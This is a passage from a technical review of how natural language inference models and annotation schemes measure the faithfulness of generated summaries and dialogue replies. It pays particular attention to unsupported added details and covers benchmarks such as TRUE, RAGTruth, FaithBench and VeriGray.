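Falke and colleagues tested the metric by using it to choose among summaries of the same news article. They generated five summaries for each of 200 articles and had crowdworkers mark the incorrect ones. For 107 articles, the five included at least one correct and one incorrect summary, so on these a perfect metric would always have ranked a correct one first.

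| How the five summaries were ranked | Incorrect summary in first place |
|---|---|
| By the summarisation system itself | 42.1% |
| At random | 50.7% |
| DA, trained on SNLI | 51.4% |
| SSE, trained on MultiNLI | 45.8% |
| ESIM, trained on SNLI | 39.3% |
| InferSent, trained on MultiNLI | 38.3% |
| BERT, trained on MultiNLI | 28.0% |

BERT removed a third of the errors, while two of the older models made the results worse. Falke and colleagues then tried the method on 100 new articles, with 100 candidate summaries for each, using ESIM because they did not have the fine-tuned BERT model at the time. The share of incorrect summaries rose from 26% to 29%. ESIM replaced an incorrect summary with a correct one 11 times and did the opposite 14 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The test gives no reason to trust ESIM, but it does not show whether BERT's much larger gain would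 have carried over to the new articles.

A simpler experiment used 373 source sentences, each with one correct and one incorrect summary sentence. BERT scored the incorrect sentence at least as high as the correct one in 35.9% of cases, and ESIM did so in 32.4%. People chose the incorrect sentence in 16.1%. In one source sentence, a house built for the former Australian prime minister Malcolm Fraser opened for inspection a day after his death. The incorrect summary says that the house "was built for inspection", and BERT gave it a 96% probability of entailment.

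No definition of entailment allows that inference, so the model made an error. Falke and colleagues suspected that the causes were the word-overlap heuristic and the change of genre from the training data to news. The summarisers' common mistakes included swapped subjects and objects, confused numbers and misattributed quotations, so the experiment is only weak evidence about added details.

Better models soon narrowed the gap without any change to the labels. In *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment*, Goyal and Durrett (2020) ran newer models on the same 373 pairs. After training on MultiNLI, RoBERTa ordered 78.3% of the pairs correctly and ELECTRA 82.0%, compared with 83.9% for people.

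### Conflicting correlations in 2020

Maynez and colleagues found stronger support for entailment. Across their XSum summaries, entailment scores correlated better with human judgements of faithfulness than two standard metrics did: ROUGE, which counts shared words, and BERTScore, which compares words by their meaning in context.

Both rival metrics compare a summary with one that a person wrote, not with the source, and neither was designed to measure faithfulness. For the article about the London mayoral candidates, the journalist's summary includes the date 2016, which the article does not support. A system that adds the same date therefore gets a higher ROUGE score. Any metric that uses the source has an advantage over these two in measuring faithfulness.

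*FEQA* (2020), by contrast, found no significant correlation between an entailment metric and human faithfulness scores in most cases. The best metric in its tests generated questions about the summary and answered them from the source. But a similar question-answering metric did much worse than an NLI model on Maynez's data. How well entailment appeared to work in 2020 depended heavily on the dataset and on the metrics it was compared with.

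### Faithful replies that are not entailed

In 2022, Honovich and colleagues combined many of these datasets in a benchmark called TRUE. It covers summaries, paraphrases and dialogue replies that should rely on a given text, with labels in one format. The usual measure on TRUE is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen faithful text scores higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one. Random guessing gives 50%. Metrics derived from NLI did best overall, but the strongest single metric used a model with 11 billion parameters, which was large for the time.

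In *With a Little Push, NLI Models can Robustly and Efficiently Predict Faithfulness*, Steen, Opitz and colleagues (2023) tried to do as well with a model about a thirtieth of that size. They noticed that some errors came from a difference between entailment and faithfulness. In one example from TRUE, the source says that American pancakes are similar to Scotch pancakes. The reply is "yes, i love american pancakes, they are like scotch pancakes", and annotators labelled it faithful. The source doesn't entail that the speaker loves pancakes, so a correct NLI model should answer neutral. But the remark needs no support from the source, like the chatbot's "Happy to help!" and unlike Dupont's nationality.

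Steen and colleagues found evidence that such remarks mislead NLI metrics in general. In two of the dialogue datasets, replies containing the word "I" tended to get lower scores, although the pronoun had almost no relation to the human labels. To correct this, they wrote a short list of phrases that should not affect a verdict, inserted a random one into each example of an NLI dataset, and kept the original label. They then trained the model further on these examples so that it could learn to disregard certain kinds of remark.

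### Half credit for neutral

Steen and colleagues also changed the score. About 2,700 faithful texts had an entailment probability near zero, and the model considered almost all of them neutral. Nearly all the texts that it considered contradictory really were unfaithful. A high probability of contradiction was therefore a more reliable sign of unfaithfulness than a low probability of entailment, and they subtracted one from the other:

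score = e − c

Here e, n and c are the probabilities of entailment, neutral and contradiction. They add up to 1, so the score equals 2e + n − 1, or e + n/2 when rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Unlike the old score, the new one gives a text half credit for being neutral.

The probabilities in the next table are invented, but they show the effect.

| Text | e | n | c | e − c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A paraphrase of the source | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
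| The reply about loving pancakes | 0.04 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| "The Belgian sprinter", no nationality in the source | 0.04 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| "The Belgian sprinter", French in the source | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.90 | −0.86 |

The last three texts are tied when scored by e alone. Scoring by e − c puts the contradiction far below the other two, which improves the ranking whenever neutral texts are faithful more often than contradictory ones. But the pancake reply and the unsupported nationality, "Belgian", still have the same score, so any threshold low enough to accept one will accept the other. A threshold of 0.5 would reject both.

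Whether neutral texts should get half credit depends on what they contain. Half credit raised the AUC by 9.1 and 6.5 points on two dialogue datasets, but by an average of only 0.4 points across the five summarisation datasets. On the data from Maynez and colleagues, where most hallucinations were additions from outside the article, the AUC fell by 0.8 points. We would expect a fall if half credit lets added details through, but the confidence interval runs from −2.1 to +0.5, so this one may be due to chance.

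The inserted phrases left the AUC on Maynez's data unchanged but raised the average over all nine datasets by 1.6 points, nearly as much as the 1.9 points from the new score. They are the safer fix for added details because training with them lets the model accept particular remarks rather than everything neutral. The third change, averaging 15 runs of the model with random parts switched off, added 0.8 points. Together the changes raised the average AUC from 79.8 to 83.2, compared with 81.5 for the 11-billion-parameter model.

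### Scoring smaller pieces

A different kind of repair is to locate the unsupported part of a sentence. Goyal and Durrett did this with dependency arcs, grammatical links between two words, such as the link from "sprinter" to its modifier "Belgian". Their model classifies each arc by whether the source entails the relation it expresses. It uses only two labels because it merges neutral and contradiction into "not entailed".

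By their definition, a sentence fails if any of its arcs does. But when they scored each sentence by its lowest arc score, the results were very unstable, so they used the average. Averaging repeats the leniency of the 2019 formula, now within a single sentence. If five of a sentence's six arcs score 1 and the one for "Belgian" scores 0, the average is still 0.83. An editor can still use the individual arc scores to find which word to check.

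The arc model was right on 83.6% of Falke's 373 pairs. This is far above the 72.3% that Goyal and Durrett measured for BERT, but only 1.6 points, or about six pairs, above a sentence-level model built on the same ELECTRA network. In a fairer comparison, with equal amounts of training data derived from MultiNLI, the arc model scored 78.5% and the sentence-level model 68.8%.

Goyal and Durrett also created examples of pure addition. They deleted a few words from a sentence, used the shortened version as the source, and labelled every arc involving the deleted words as not entailed. Adding such examples to the training data raised the share of arcs the model classified correctly in a test of this kind from about 74% to 98%. The test examples came from the same procedure as the training examples, so the 98% figure probably overstates how well the model would do on real summaries. Still, a model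 can evidently learn to detect added words when the labels consistently mark them.

InFusE, a method by Zhang and colleagues, changes the size of both texts. For each summary sentence, it ranks the source sentences by entailment and adds them to the premise one at a time, stopping when the neutral probability no longer falls. This lets it check the Lufthansa summary against two separate source sentences. A second version also splits long summary sentences into shorter ones and uses the lowest score among them.

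On a collection of news, scientific, government and meeting summaries, the average AUC was 58.7% when the model received the whole document, 65.8% with InFusE and 66.1% with splitting. Splitting helped with the complex sentences of scientific papers and meetings but lowered the score on one news collection from 76.2% to 73.3%. The splitter separates clauses, not single words. In the Lufthansa example, it separated the legal challenge from the unsupported claim that the strike could cancel more than 1,000 flights, but it did not separate out "German airline". "The Belgian sprinter Marc Dupont won the 100 metres" has only one clause, so this splitter would probably leave it whole.

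Zhang and colleagues found that InFusE gave some unfaithful sentences scores close to 1. Most of the sentences they examined shared nearly all their words with the source and differed in a few words or in word order. A copied sentence with one added adjective fits that description.

### Judging a sentence before it ends

In *PrefixNLI* (Harary, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025), the hypothesis is the beginning of a text and may stop mid-sentence. It counts as entailed if some sensible continuation would make a complete text that the source entails. No continuation can repair an unsupported detail, so "The Belgian sprinter Marc Dupont" would fail before the text mentioned the race, even though the rest of the sentence is well supported.

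Harary and colleagues trained a model on this task using summaries in which GPT-4 had marked or inserted an unsupported phrase. They labeled every beginning that stopped before the phrase as entailment and every beginning that included all of it as non-entailment. They tested the model on two human-annotated datasets using the F1 score for unfaithful beginnings, which combines the share of flagged beginnings that are unfaithful with the share of unfaithful beginnings that are flagged.

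| Model | Edited news summaries | RAGTruth summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on beginnings | 69.8 | 27.5 |
| MiniCheck, an existing checker of similar size | 72.9 | 33.3 |
| After training on beginnings | 78.1 | 47.6 |

Scores on RAGTruth are low partly because errors are rare. About 8% of its beginnings are unfaithful, compared with half in the other dataset, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms for each correct one. The new model also outperformed its predecessor on complete sentences, so its advantage did not come only from handling fragments better.

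One of its successes resembles the Dupont case. The source describes a man whose enlistment in the US Army ended before he began basic training, and the text begins "A US Army veteran has been arrested". The two models not trained on beginnings accepted this, but the new one rejected "veteran". Like "Belgian", the word is a description added to the subject, but here the source gives reason to think it is false.

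Harary and colleagues then used the model to guide summarisation. Whenever a possible next word had an entailment probability p below 0.5, they lowered that word's score in proportion to log(p/(1 − p)). When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model summarised XSum articles this way, a separate entailment-based checker accepted 87.0% of summary sentences, up from 81.5%. The checker may miss the same errors as the guiding model because both are based on entailment, but ratings by GPT-4.1 also improved.

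### Training on altered summaries

Utama, Bambrick and colleagues (2022), in *FALSESUM*, kept the usual sentence-level metric and changed its training data. They took news articles with human-written summaries and trained a language model to rewrite the summaries unfaithfully. Some rewrites combined facts from the article wrongly, and others contained invented facts. They also trained the model to restore deleted adjectives and adverbs, for example expanding "minister" to "recently elected prime minister", so that it would learn to invent modifiers. They labelled the original summaries as entailment and the rewrites as non-entailment, with no separate neutral label.

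Utama and colleagues added 100,000 of these examples to MultiNLI and trained RoBERTa on the mixture. The table gives the model's average score on four summarisation benchmarks, where guessing would score about 50. For comparison, they tried equal amounts of data from other collections.

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| MultiNLI, short inputs | 57.1 |
| The same model, with the source split into sentences | 66.6 |
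| MultiNLI, long inputs | 51.4 |
| MultiNLI and ANLI | 53.2 |
| MultiNLI and DocNLI | 55.4 |
| MultiNLI and FactCC | 69.0 |
| MultiNLI and Falsesum | 74.2 |

Removing the examples meant to contain invented details lowered performance by 2.2 points, compared with 5.0 for those with wrongly combined facts. Utama and colleagues attribute the difference to the benchmarks, which contain more wrong combinations. The examples meant to contain invented details were also less reliable as training data. In a manual check, 19% of the summaries in that group were faithful, and only 65% contained the intended type of error. The experiment shows that suitable examples help, but it probably understates how much a model could learn about added details from cleaner data.

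### Clinical trial summaries

Newer summarisers still add unsupported claims. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise the records of 200 clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers. A small NLI model compared each summary sentence with the full trial record, and the metric was the average entailment probability. One annotator rated 51 of the summaries from 1 to 3 on six aspects of faithfulness. Unsupported claims were the most serious weakness, with an average rating of 1.55, although the prompts had told the models to use only the record.

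The entailment score correlated modestly with the ratings overall (0.304), but its correlation with the rating for unsupported claims was −0.058 (p = 0.686). With 51 summaries, the 95% confidence interval for the second correlation is about −0.33 to 0.22, so a strong positive relation is unlikely but a weak one is possible. The second correlation also depends on one person's judgment of what counts as unsupported.

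Williams suggests that a plausible claim can get a normal entailment score because nothing in the record conflicts with it. Under strict entailment, such a claim is neutral and should score low. If this explanation is right, the model is treating the absence of conflict as support, much like an annotator who accommodates "Belgian". But Williams did not test the explanation by looking at the scores of individual unsupported sentences.

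Another possible explanation is that almost all the scores were low. The three summarisers averaged 0.16, 0.17 and 0.25, which taken literally would mean that the records supported few of the sentences. If a metric also gives supported sentences low scores, it has little room to score unsupported ones lower. The prompts also asked the summarisers to acknowledge missing data. A sentence saying that a record gives no information on side effects is faithful, but an NLI model may label it neutral.

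### A rule that ignored neutral

A second test from 2026 shows how a rule can discard a correct judgement. In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar, 2026), a system had to decide whether scientific texts supported a claim, contradicted it or gave too little evidence. For each claim, it retrieved the five most relevant sentences from the source, and an NLI model compared each of them with the claim. The system weighted the probabilities by the relevance Rᵢ of each sentence and added them up:

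E = Σᵢ Rᵢeᵢ, C = Σᵢ Rᵢcᵢ, P = E / (E + C)

The verdict was "support" if P was at least 0.52 and "contradict" if P was at most 0.48. The system ignored the neutral probability and could answer "not enough evidence" only if P fell between 0.48 and 0.52, which required the small probabilities of entailment and contradiction to be almost equal.

Of the 1,025 claims that lacked evidence, the system misjudged 978, calling 447 supported and 531 contradicted. In 61.5% of these errors, or about 600 claims, more than 90% of the weighted probability was neutral. In one case, the neutral probability was 97% and P was 0.551, so the remaining 3% was roughly 1.7% entailment and 1.3% contradiction. The rule discarded the model's correct neutral prediction and returned "support" based on this small difference.

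Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues ignored neutral probabilities because, when one sentence supports a claim and the other four are about something else, the average is mostly neutral even though the claim has good support. They chose the rule and its threshold using 166 other claims, all either supported or contradicted. "Not enough evidence" was always a wrong answer for those claims, so the tuning favoured a rule that almost never gives it.

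Adding a cut-off for neutral probability would not have solved the problem, because another claim was 96% neutral by the same calculation even though the source supported it. For the other 38.5% of the errors, about 380 claims, the model assigned at least 10% of the weighted probability to entailment or contradiction, so its judgements may be partly responsible.

Three small general-purpose language models did much better with the same five sentences. Qwen3 8B identified 96% of the claims that lacked evidence, Llama 3.1 8B 93% and Mistral 7B 80%, compared with 5% for the NLI system. The models were given all five sentences together, and their instructions offered "not enough evidence" as an answer, so the comparison tests the rule as well as the models. Qwen3 also gave that answer for a third of the claims that the source supported.

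### Long sources

The same NLI model did poorly on long documents when it saw only the beginning of each one, a problem unrelated to labels. In *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, Faujdar and Kadvani (2026) used the model to detect hallucinated summaries that ChatGPT had generated for the HaluEval benchmark. They initially gave it only the first 800 characters of each source, although half of the sources were longer than about 3,450 characters. The AUC was 0.567, close to guessing.

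With 1,600 characters of the source, the AUC rose to 0.629, but with 3,200 it fell to 0.577 because most inputs then exceeded the length the model was designed for. The best result, 0.683, came from dividing the source into chunks and comparing every summary sentence with every chunk, which took about twenty times as much computation. The model and the summaries were the same throughout, so a good part of the original failure came from cutting off the source, which can make a detail look added when its support is in the missing part.

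Faujdar and Kadvani got their best result by averaging scores over the summary sentences, as in the 2019 formula. Taking the minimum gave an AUC of only 0.633, even though a single unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. Noise is a likely reason, because small errors add up across sentences as they do across atomic claims. One wrongly low score determines the minimum, and so the verdict on the whole summary, but has less effect on the average.

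The human labels in a benchmark can also favour averaging. *Averaging Bias* reports that labels for whole summaries are often closer to the average of the sentence-level judgements than to the minimum. On such a benchmark, a metric that misses one unsupported sentence may match the annotators' labels better than a stricter metric.

In the Falsesum experiments, splitting the source into sentences raised the MultiNLI model's score by almost 10 points, but training on the longer premises of ANLI and DocNLI brought little improvement. Utama and colleagues concluded that the difference in length between training premises and source documents may not be the main problem.

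### Unfamiliar genres

The effect of genre is harder to separate from other causes. Zhang and colleagues got their lowest scores on chemistry papers, meeting transcripts and sets of several news articles, with AUCs between about 49% and 59% for both versions of InFusE. They attribute these scores to unfamiliar vocabulary and style in the first two and repetition across articles in the third. But these sources also differ from ordinary news stories in length and how their summaries combine information, and no experiment changed the genre alone. The 2026 verification test has a similar problem, because all the claims that lacked evidence came from a clinical dataset and all the contradicted claims came from another collection.

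The Falsesum comparison is some evidence that training on news text is not enough. DocNLI, FactCC and Falsesum all contain examples made from news stories or their summaries, yet models trained on them scored 55.4, 69.0 and 74.2 respectively. The datasets differ mainly in how their false examples were made. DocNLI replaced words and sentences, FactCC applied fixed rules such as swapping names, and Falsesum used a language model to write plausible errors into real summaries.

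## What annotation schemes made for faithfulness change

A model trained on NLI data is only as strict about added details as its training labels. Researchers have therefore also had annotators label generated text under rules written for faithfulness. These rules differ from the NLI instructions in four ways: the question annotators answer, the labels they can choose, how much text each label covers, and how they may use external knowledge.

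### The "according to" test

SNLI's workers wrote sentences that were definitely true of a photo. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) present a framework called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), which assesses whether a sentence is supported by a source rather than whether it is true. A sentence s is attributable to a source P if a "generic hearer" would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to P, s".

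In their main example, a passage says that George Harrison was born on 25 February 1943 and that his first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, came out in November 1968. It is fair to say that, according to the passage, Harrison was 25 when the album was released, because a reader can work out his age from the two dates even though the passage doesn't state it. A chatbot might say only "he was 25 years old", which nobody can check without knowing who "he" is and which moment is meant. Annotators therefore judge the full meaning of a reply in the context of its conversation.

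The test avoids some of the oddities of strict entailment. Every source strictly entails that "El Paso is the capital of Texas or it is not", but few people would agree that this is so "according to" a report of a 100-metre race. The test also separates support from probability, because the level of confidence in the definition is the hearer's confidence that the source supports the sentence. If a source reports that John entered a raffle, he almost certainly lost, but we still would not say that he lost "according to" the source.

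The test is weak on descriptions such as "Belgian", because English speakers often add their own descriptions to what they report. Someone who knows that Dupont is Belgian could naturally say "According to the report, the Belgian sprinter Marc Dupont won", even if the report gives no nationality. Annotators who apply the test casually might therefore accept the same small details that NLI annotators accommodate.

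The instructions to annotators make this less likely. Annotators had to reject a whole output if any of its information was unsupported, or if it changed "even only slight details". In one case, a person wrote that the song "You'll Never Walk Alone" comes from *Carousel*, a 1945 musical by Rodgers and Hammerstein. The source, a passage about Liverpool football club, names the musical and its creators but not the year, and the annotators marked the answer as not attributable. The year is correct and, like "Belgian", is a single modifier in a sentence about something else.

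A lot of human writing fails such a strict rule. In a sample of summaries from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, only 54.1% of the understandable ones written by journalists were attributable to their articles, compared with 99.4% of the understandable ones from a system that copied sentences. One journalist's summary said Blackpool were bottom of their league, which was not in the article. Rashkin and colleagues suggest that the writer expected readers of the sports pages to know it already.

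They also found that people were more forgiving of unclear wording when they could see the source, because the source helped them fill in what was missing. Annotators therefore first judged whether they could understand an output without the source, and saw the source only if they could. Nine trained, full-time annotators did the work, with five judging each output. On attribution, pairs of annotators agreed 88% to 92% of the time, depending on the dataset, and Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.69 and 0.79.

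Two of the researchers judged 50 examples from each of two datasets. Their agreement with the annotators was lower, with an alpha of 0.61 for summaries and 0.54 for answers in conversations. The researchers tended to be stricter. For example, annotators accepted an answer about John Mayer from a document that mostly called him just "mayer". The researchers rejected it, probably because the document left some doubt about who he was.

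The researchers acknowledge that the "generic hearer" is an idealisation. In one of their examples, a source gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a sentence says that the whole *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but a reader has to know that these three films make up the trilogy. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* criticises the framework because guidelines built on a generic hearer often leave open how much common knowledge real annotators may use. The "according to" test rules out "Belgian" when the source has no clue to Dupont's nationality, but it does not settle whether the word is acceptable in variant D, where he runs for the Belgian team.

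### Dividing the neutral label

Falke and colleagues had counted both neutral and contradictory sentences as errors. The BEGIN benchmark, which covers chatbot replies based on a Wikipedia passage, initially separated the two. In *Evaluating Groundedness in Dialogue Systems*, Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues (2021) kept the entailment and contradiction labels and split neutral into three. They collected labels for 8,113 replies by two small language models, GPT-2 and T5. The shares below come from the tenth of the data that they set aside for development.

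| Label | When it applies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | The evidence supports the reply | 33.6% |
| Hallucination | The reply is on topic but contains something the evidence cannot verify | 32.2% |
| Generic | The reply is too vague to convey information | 27.5% |
| Off-topic | The reply has nothing to do with the evidence | 6.1% |
| Contradiction | The reply conflicts with the evidence | 0.6% |

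About two thirds of the replies would have been labeled neutral in an NLI dataset, but only about half of those were neutral because they added something unverifiable. The new labels separate an unsupported detail, such as "Belgian sprinter", from a harmless remark, such as "That's so interesting", whereas NLI labels both neutral.

Annotation schemes made for faithfulness also showed that three versions of BERT, one of them trained on MultiNLI alone, often confused hallucination with entailment but seldom confused generic or off-topic replies with it. In one example, the evidence says that early skiers used one long pole or spear, and the reply says that they "were the first" to do so. Annotators labelled the reply a hallucination, but all three models predicted entailment. With a single neutral label, researchers could not have seen that the errors were concentrated in replies with unverifiable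 additions.

Annotators rated each reply from 1 to 5 on several questions, including whether it contained personal opinions, whether it contradicted the evidence and whether the evidence supported all of it. A fixed procedure then went through these labels in order and assigned the first one that fit the ratings. In the published order, lack of support comes before contradiction, so a reply that called a French sprinter Belgian would normally get a low rating for support and be labelled a hallucination, whatever its rating for contradiction. This may be one reason contradictions are so rare in the data.

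The order affects vague replies too, because "generic" comes before "hallucination". Dziri and colleagues estimate that 78% of the generic replies in the development set may also contain hallucinated information. Personal remarks count as hallucinations under these rules, so the chatbot's reply about loving American pancakes would fail, although annotators for another dataset accepted it. Agreement on the individual questions was fairly low, with an average alpha of about 0.41.

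The final version of BEGIN appeared in 2022 as *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*. It replaced the five labels with three: fully attributable, not attributable and generic. The change from "groundedness" to "attribution" in the title reflects the change in the question. An unsupported nationality and one that conflicts with the source now get the same label, which is enough for a pass-or-fail check. But an editor would have to check the source again to know whether to delete "Belgian" or replace it with "French".

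Some annotation schemes still use labels close to those of NLI. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) had annotators label each sentence of an answer as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary. Contradicted and not-mentioned sentences count as unfaithful, and supplementary ones as faithful. Whether such a scheme counts an added detail as faithful therefore depends on how annotators distinguish "supplementary" from "not mentioned".

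### Marking the unsupported words

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) changed the unit that people judge by having them mark the exact words in a response that the source material did not support. It collected 17,790 responses from six language models released in 2023, including GPT-4. The models had answered questions, summarised news or described businesses using source material in their prompts. Two annotators independently marked each response, and a third reviewed cases where they differed considerably.

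Each marked span either conflicts with the material or is "baseless information", which nothing in the material supports. Both types can be evident or subtle. A wrong number is an evident conflict, and a change of wording that alters the implications is a subtle one. Baseless information is evident when the model invents facts, and subtle when it adds details, opinions or feelings inferred by going beyond the text.

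In the Dupont summary, annotators would mark only the word "Belgian". They would label the span baseless information if the source omits his nationality, or conflict if the source gives a different one. They can also mark two faults in the same sentence separately. In "the 19-year-old Belgian sprinter", they would mark the age as unsupported and the nationality as wrong.

Niu and colleagues counted true additions as hallucinations, such as the name of a local officer who is unnamed in the source or a claim that a restaurant takes credit cards. They reasoned that language models often get such details wrong, partly because their knowledge goes out of date. But they gave these spans an extra mark, "implicit_true", if the information might be correct, so that users of the dataset can choose to accept them. When a field in a business record was empty, such as the one for Wi-Fi, some models generated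 text saying that the business did not have the feature. Annotators marked this as baseless information too, because an empty field does not show that the feature is absent.

Baseless information was much more common than conflict, especially in answers to questions. The two annotators agreed on 91.8% of responses but only 78.8% of spans, so it was harder to agree on which words were at fault than on whether a response had a fault. Neither figure is corrected for chance agreement.

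Researchers who reuse the dataset often discard this detail. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) treats a response as hallucinated if it contains any marked span, so an accurate answer with "Belgian" wrongly added gets the same label as one that is entirely invented. Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, converted the spans into sentence labels and measured how much less likely each sentence became when a language model could no longer see the source. Scoring sentences individually identified the unsupported ones better than giving the whole answer one score, raising AUC by between 0.033 and 0.071 on three benchmarks.

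Another way to keep more information is to allow several labels for each sentence. Tanaka, Keyaki and Komachi (2026), in *Constructing a Dataset for Hallucination Detection in Japanese Summarization*, did this for 1,938 sentences from summaries by three language models. Annotators first marked the words that seemed wrong, then chose labels. If an article reports that Dupont beat Jansen and the summary says that the Belgian sprinter Jansen beat Dupont, the sentence would get an intrinsic label for reversing the result and an extrinsic one for adding the nationality.

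Tanaka and colleagues also added a label for paraphrases that shift the meaning, which they consider unfaithful but not hallucinations. For example, an article reports a suggestion that Pakistan might lose preferential treatment, and the summary calls it a warning. With this label, annotators can mark such changes of wording without treating them as added facts.

### Benign and questionable additions

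FaithBench is a benchmark of 750 summaries, made by ten language models from 75 passages. Bao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FaithBench*, chose passages for which automatic detectors often disagreed about the summaries, so its error rates are higher than they would be for ordinary text. Eleven annotators marked spans and gave reasons for their labels. They could choose from three main categories:

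- **Questionable** spans are not clearly hallucinations, and people may classify them differently.
- **Benign** spans are clearly hallucinations, but world knowledge, common sense or logic supports them and a reader would find them acceptable or welcome.
- **Unwanted** spans are clear hallucinations that are not benign. They are intrinsic if the passage contradicts them, and extrinsic if they are neither supported by the passage, nor inferable from it, nor factual.

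The word "factual" in the last definition makes the label depend on whether the added detail is true, a question that faithfulness was meant to exclude. In variant A, where Dupont is Belgian, the addition is benign if readers would welcome it. In variant B, where he is not, it is an unwanted extrinsic hallucination. The source and summary are the same in both variants, so annotators can no longer decide from the two texts alone.

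How benign additions are treated can change how models compare. Bao and colleagues gave each summary the worst label among its spans, then calculated hallucination rates in three ways. These are four of the ten models, all from 2024 or earlier.

| Model | Unwanted only | Unwanted or questionable | Unwanted, questionable or benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.0% | 53.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.0% | 53.3% | 61.3% |
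| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.0% | 54.7% | 68.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.0% | 61.3% | 82.7% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B tie for third place if only unwanted hallucinations count. If benign ones count too, as the definition of faithfulness requires, Llama stays third and Claude falls to seventh. In about a fifth of Claude's summaries, the worst fault was a benign addition.

Most automatic detectors scored near 50% on FaithBench, the level of guessing, and the best reached a balanced accuracy of 62.3%. Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's accuracy on faithful texts and its accuracy on unfaithful ones. But this test grouped benign summaries with consistent ones. If a summary's only fault was an unsupported but true nationality, a detector that flagged it would have been marked wrong even though it applied the definition of faithfulness correctly.

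The two middle categories, "benign" and "questionable", were hard to apply. Before annotators discussed their disagreements, agreement was in some cases as low as zero. Afterward, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.749 for "consistent" and "unwanted" alone, 0.679 with "benign" as a third category, and 0.582 with "questionable" as the third and "benign" merged into "consistent". One difficulty is that readers differ in what they find acceptable, much as the result of the "according to" test depends on the hearer.

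### A separate label for external knowledge

*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* tries to replace this appeal to readers with logical definitions. It introduces VeriGray, a benchmark in which annotators work through a decision tree for each sentence of a summary. They first decide whether the sentence states a fact. If it doesn't, as with "Would you like to learn more?", they label it "no-fact". Otherwise, they decide whether the document supports it. For supported sentences, they decide whether the support is explicit. For unsupported ones, they consider whether the document contradicts the sentence and whether outside knowledge would fill the gap.

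In the definitions, D is the document, E is external knowledge and s is the sentence. D ⊨ s means that the document logically implies the sentence, ¬s is the sentence's negation, and D ∪ E is the document combined with external knowledge.

| Label | Definition |
|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | D ⊨ s, and every event, relation or state in s has an equivalent in D |
| Implicitly supported | D ⊨ s, but s is not explicitly supported |
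| Contradicting | D ⊨ ¬s |
| Fabricated | D ⊭ s, D ⊭ ¬s and D ∪ E ⊭ s |
| Out-dependent | D ⊭ s, but D ∪ E ⊨ s |

A sentence counts as "ambiguous" if it has several plausible readings that lead to different labels. For example, one summary says that a factory moved "due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The document supports this if 2007 is the year of the protests, but not if it is the year of the move.

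E excludes knowledge of the language, which annotators may always use. They need E to know that Lyon is in France, but not to know that a dog is an animal. The definitions also assume that D and E do not contradict each other, because an inconsistent D ∪ E would imply every sentence.

In the main example of an out-dependent sentence, Jack Nicklaus got his first green jacket in 1963 and his sixth in 1986, according to the document, and the summary states that he won the Masters Tournament six times. A golf fan who knows that the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket may think that the document states the six wins outright. Other readers would have to look up what the jacket means. An annotator who chooses "out-dependent" records that the summary relies on this outside fact, without having to decide whether everyone should know it.

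Under strict entailment, the NLI label would be neutral for both the golf sentence and a false claim that Nicklaus has five brothers. VeriGray divides neutral sentences by whether external knowledge supports them, so the summary in variant A is out-dependent and the one in variant B is fabricated.

"Out-dependent" still covers two different cases. In the golf example, the document mentions the six jackets, and the reader needs only a general fact about the tournament to interpret them. In variant A, the annotator has to look up the added fact itself, because the document gives no information about Dupont's nationality. Annotators could use any reliable web page, so a true addition can be out-dependent even if it has almost nothing to do with the document. To prevent this, NIST's earlier guidelines for textual entailment required that background knowledge alone not establish the hypothesis.

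VeriGray contains 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries. The documents and some of the summaries come from FaithBench, and newer models, including GPT-5, wrote the rest. Two graduate students labelled each sentence. They had to cite a web page for every out-dependent label, and the dataset includes copies of these pages. They also reviewed their labels wherever any of five language models disagreed, except for sentences already labelled out-dependent or ambiguous.

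| Category | Share of sentences |
|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | 63% |
| Implicitly supported | 13% |
| Fabricated or contradicting | 14%, including 11% fabricated |
| Out-dependent | 8% |
| Ambiguous | Less than 1% |

For GPT-5, about 6% of sentences were fabricated or contradicting, and 15% were out-dependent or ambiguous. If ambiguous sentences were as rare for GPT-5 as in the whole dataset, counting its out-dependent sentences as errors because they rely on external knowledge would more than triple its apparent rate of unfaithfulness. For Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, 29% of sentences were fabricated or contradicting.

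The benchmark also tested automatic detectors. The main test used only clearly faithful or unfaithful sentences, leaving out the out-dependent, ambiguous and no-fact ones. In the table, recall is the share of unfaithful sentences that a detector flagged, and precision is the share of flagged sentences that were unfaithful.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with retrieved web pages | 81.4% | 69.3% | 66.1% |
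| GPT-5 | 80.0% | 67.9% | 61.1% |
| MiniCheck 7B | 61.8% | 27.9% | 55.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61.2% | 23.0% | 86.8% |
| InFusE | 46.6% | 37.3% | 13.5% |

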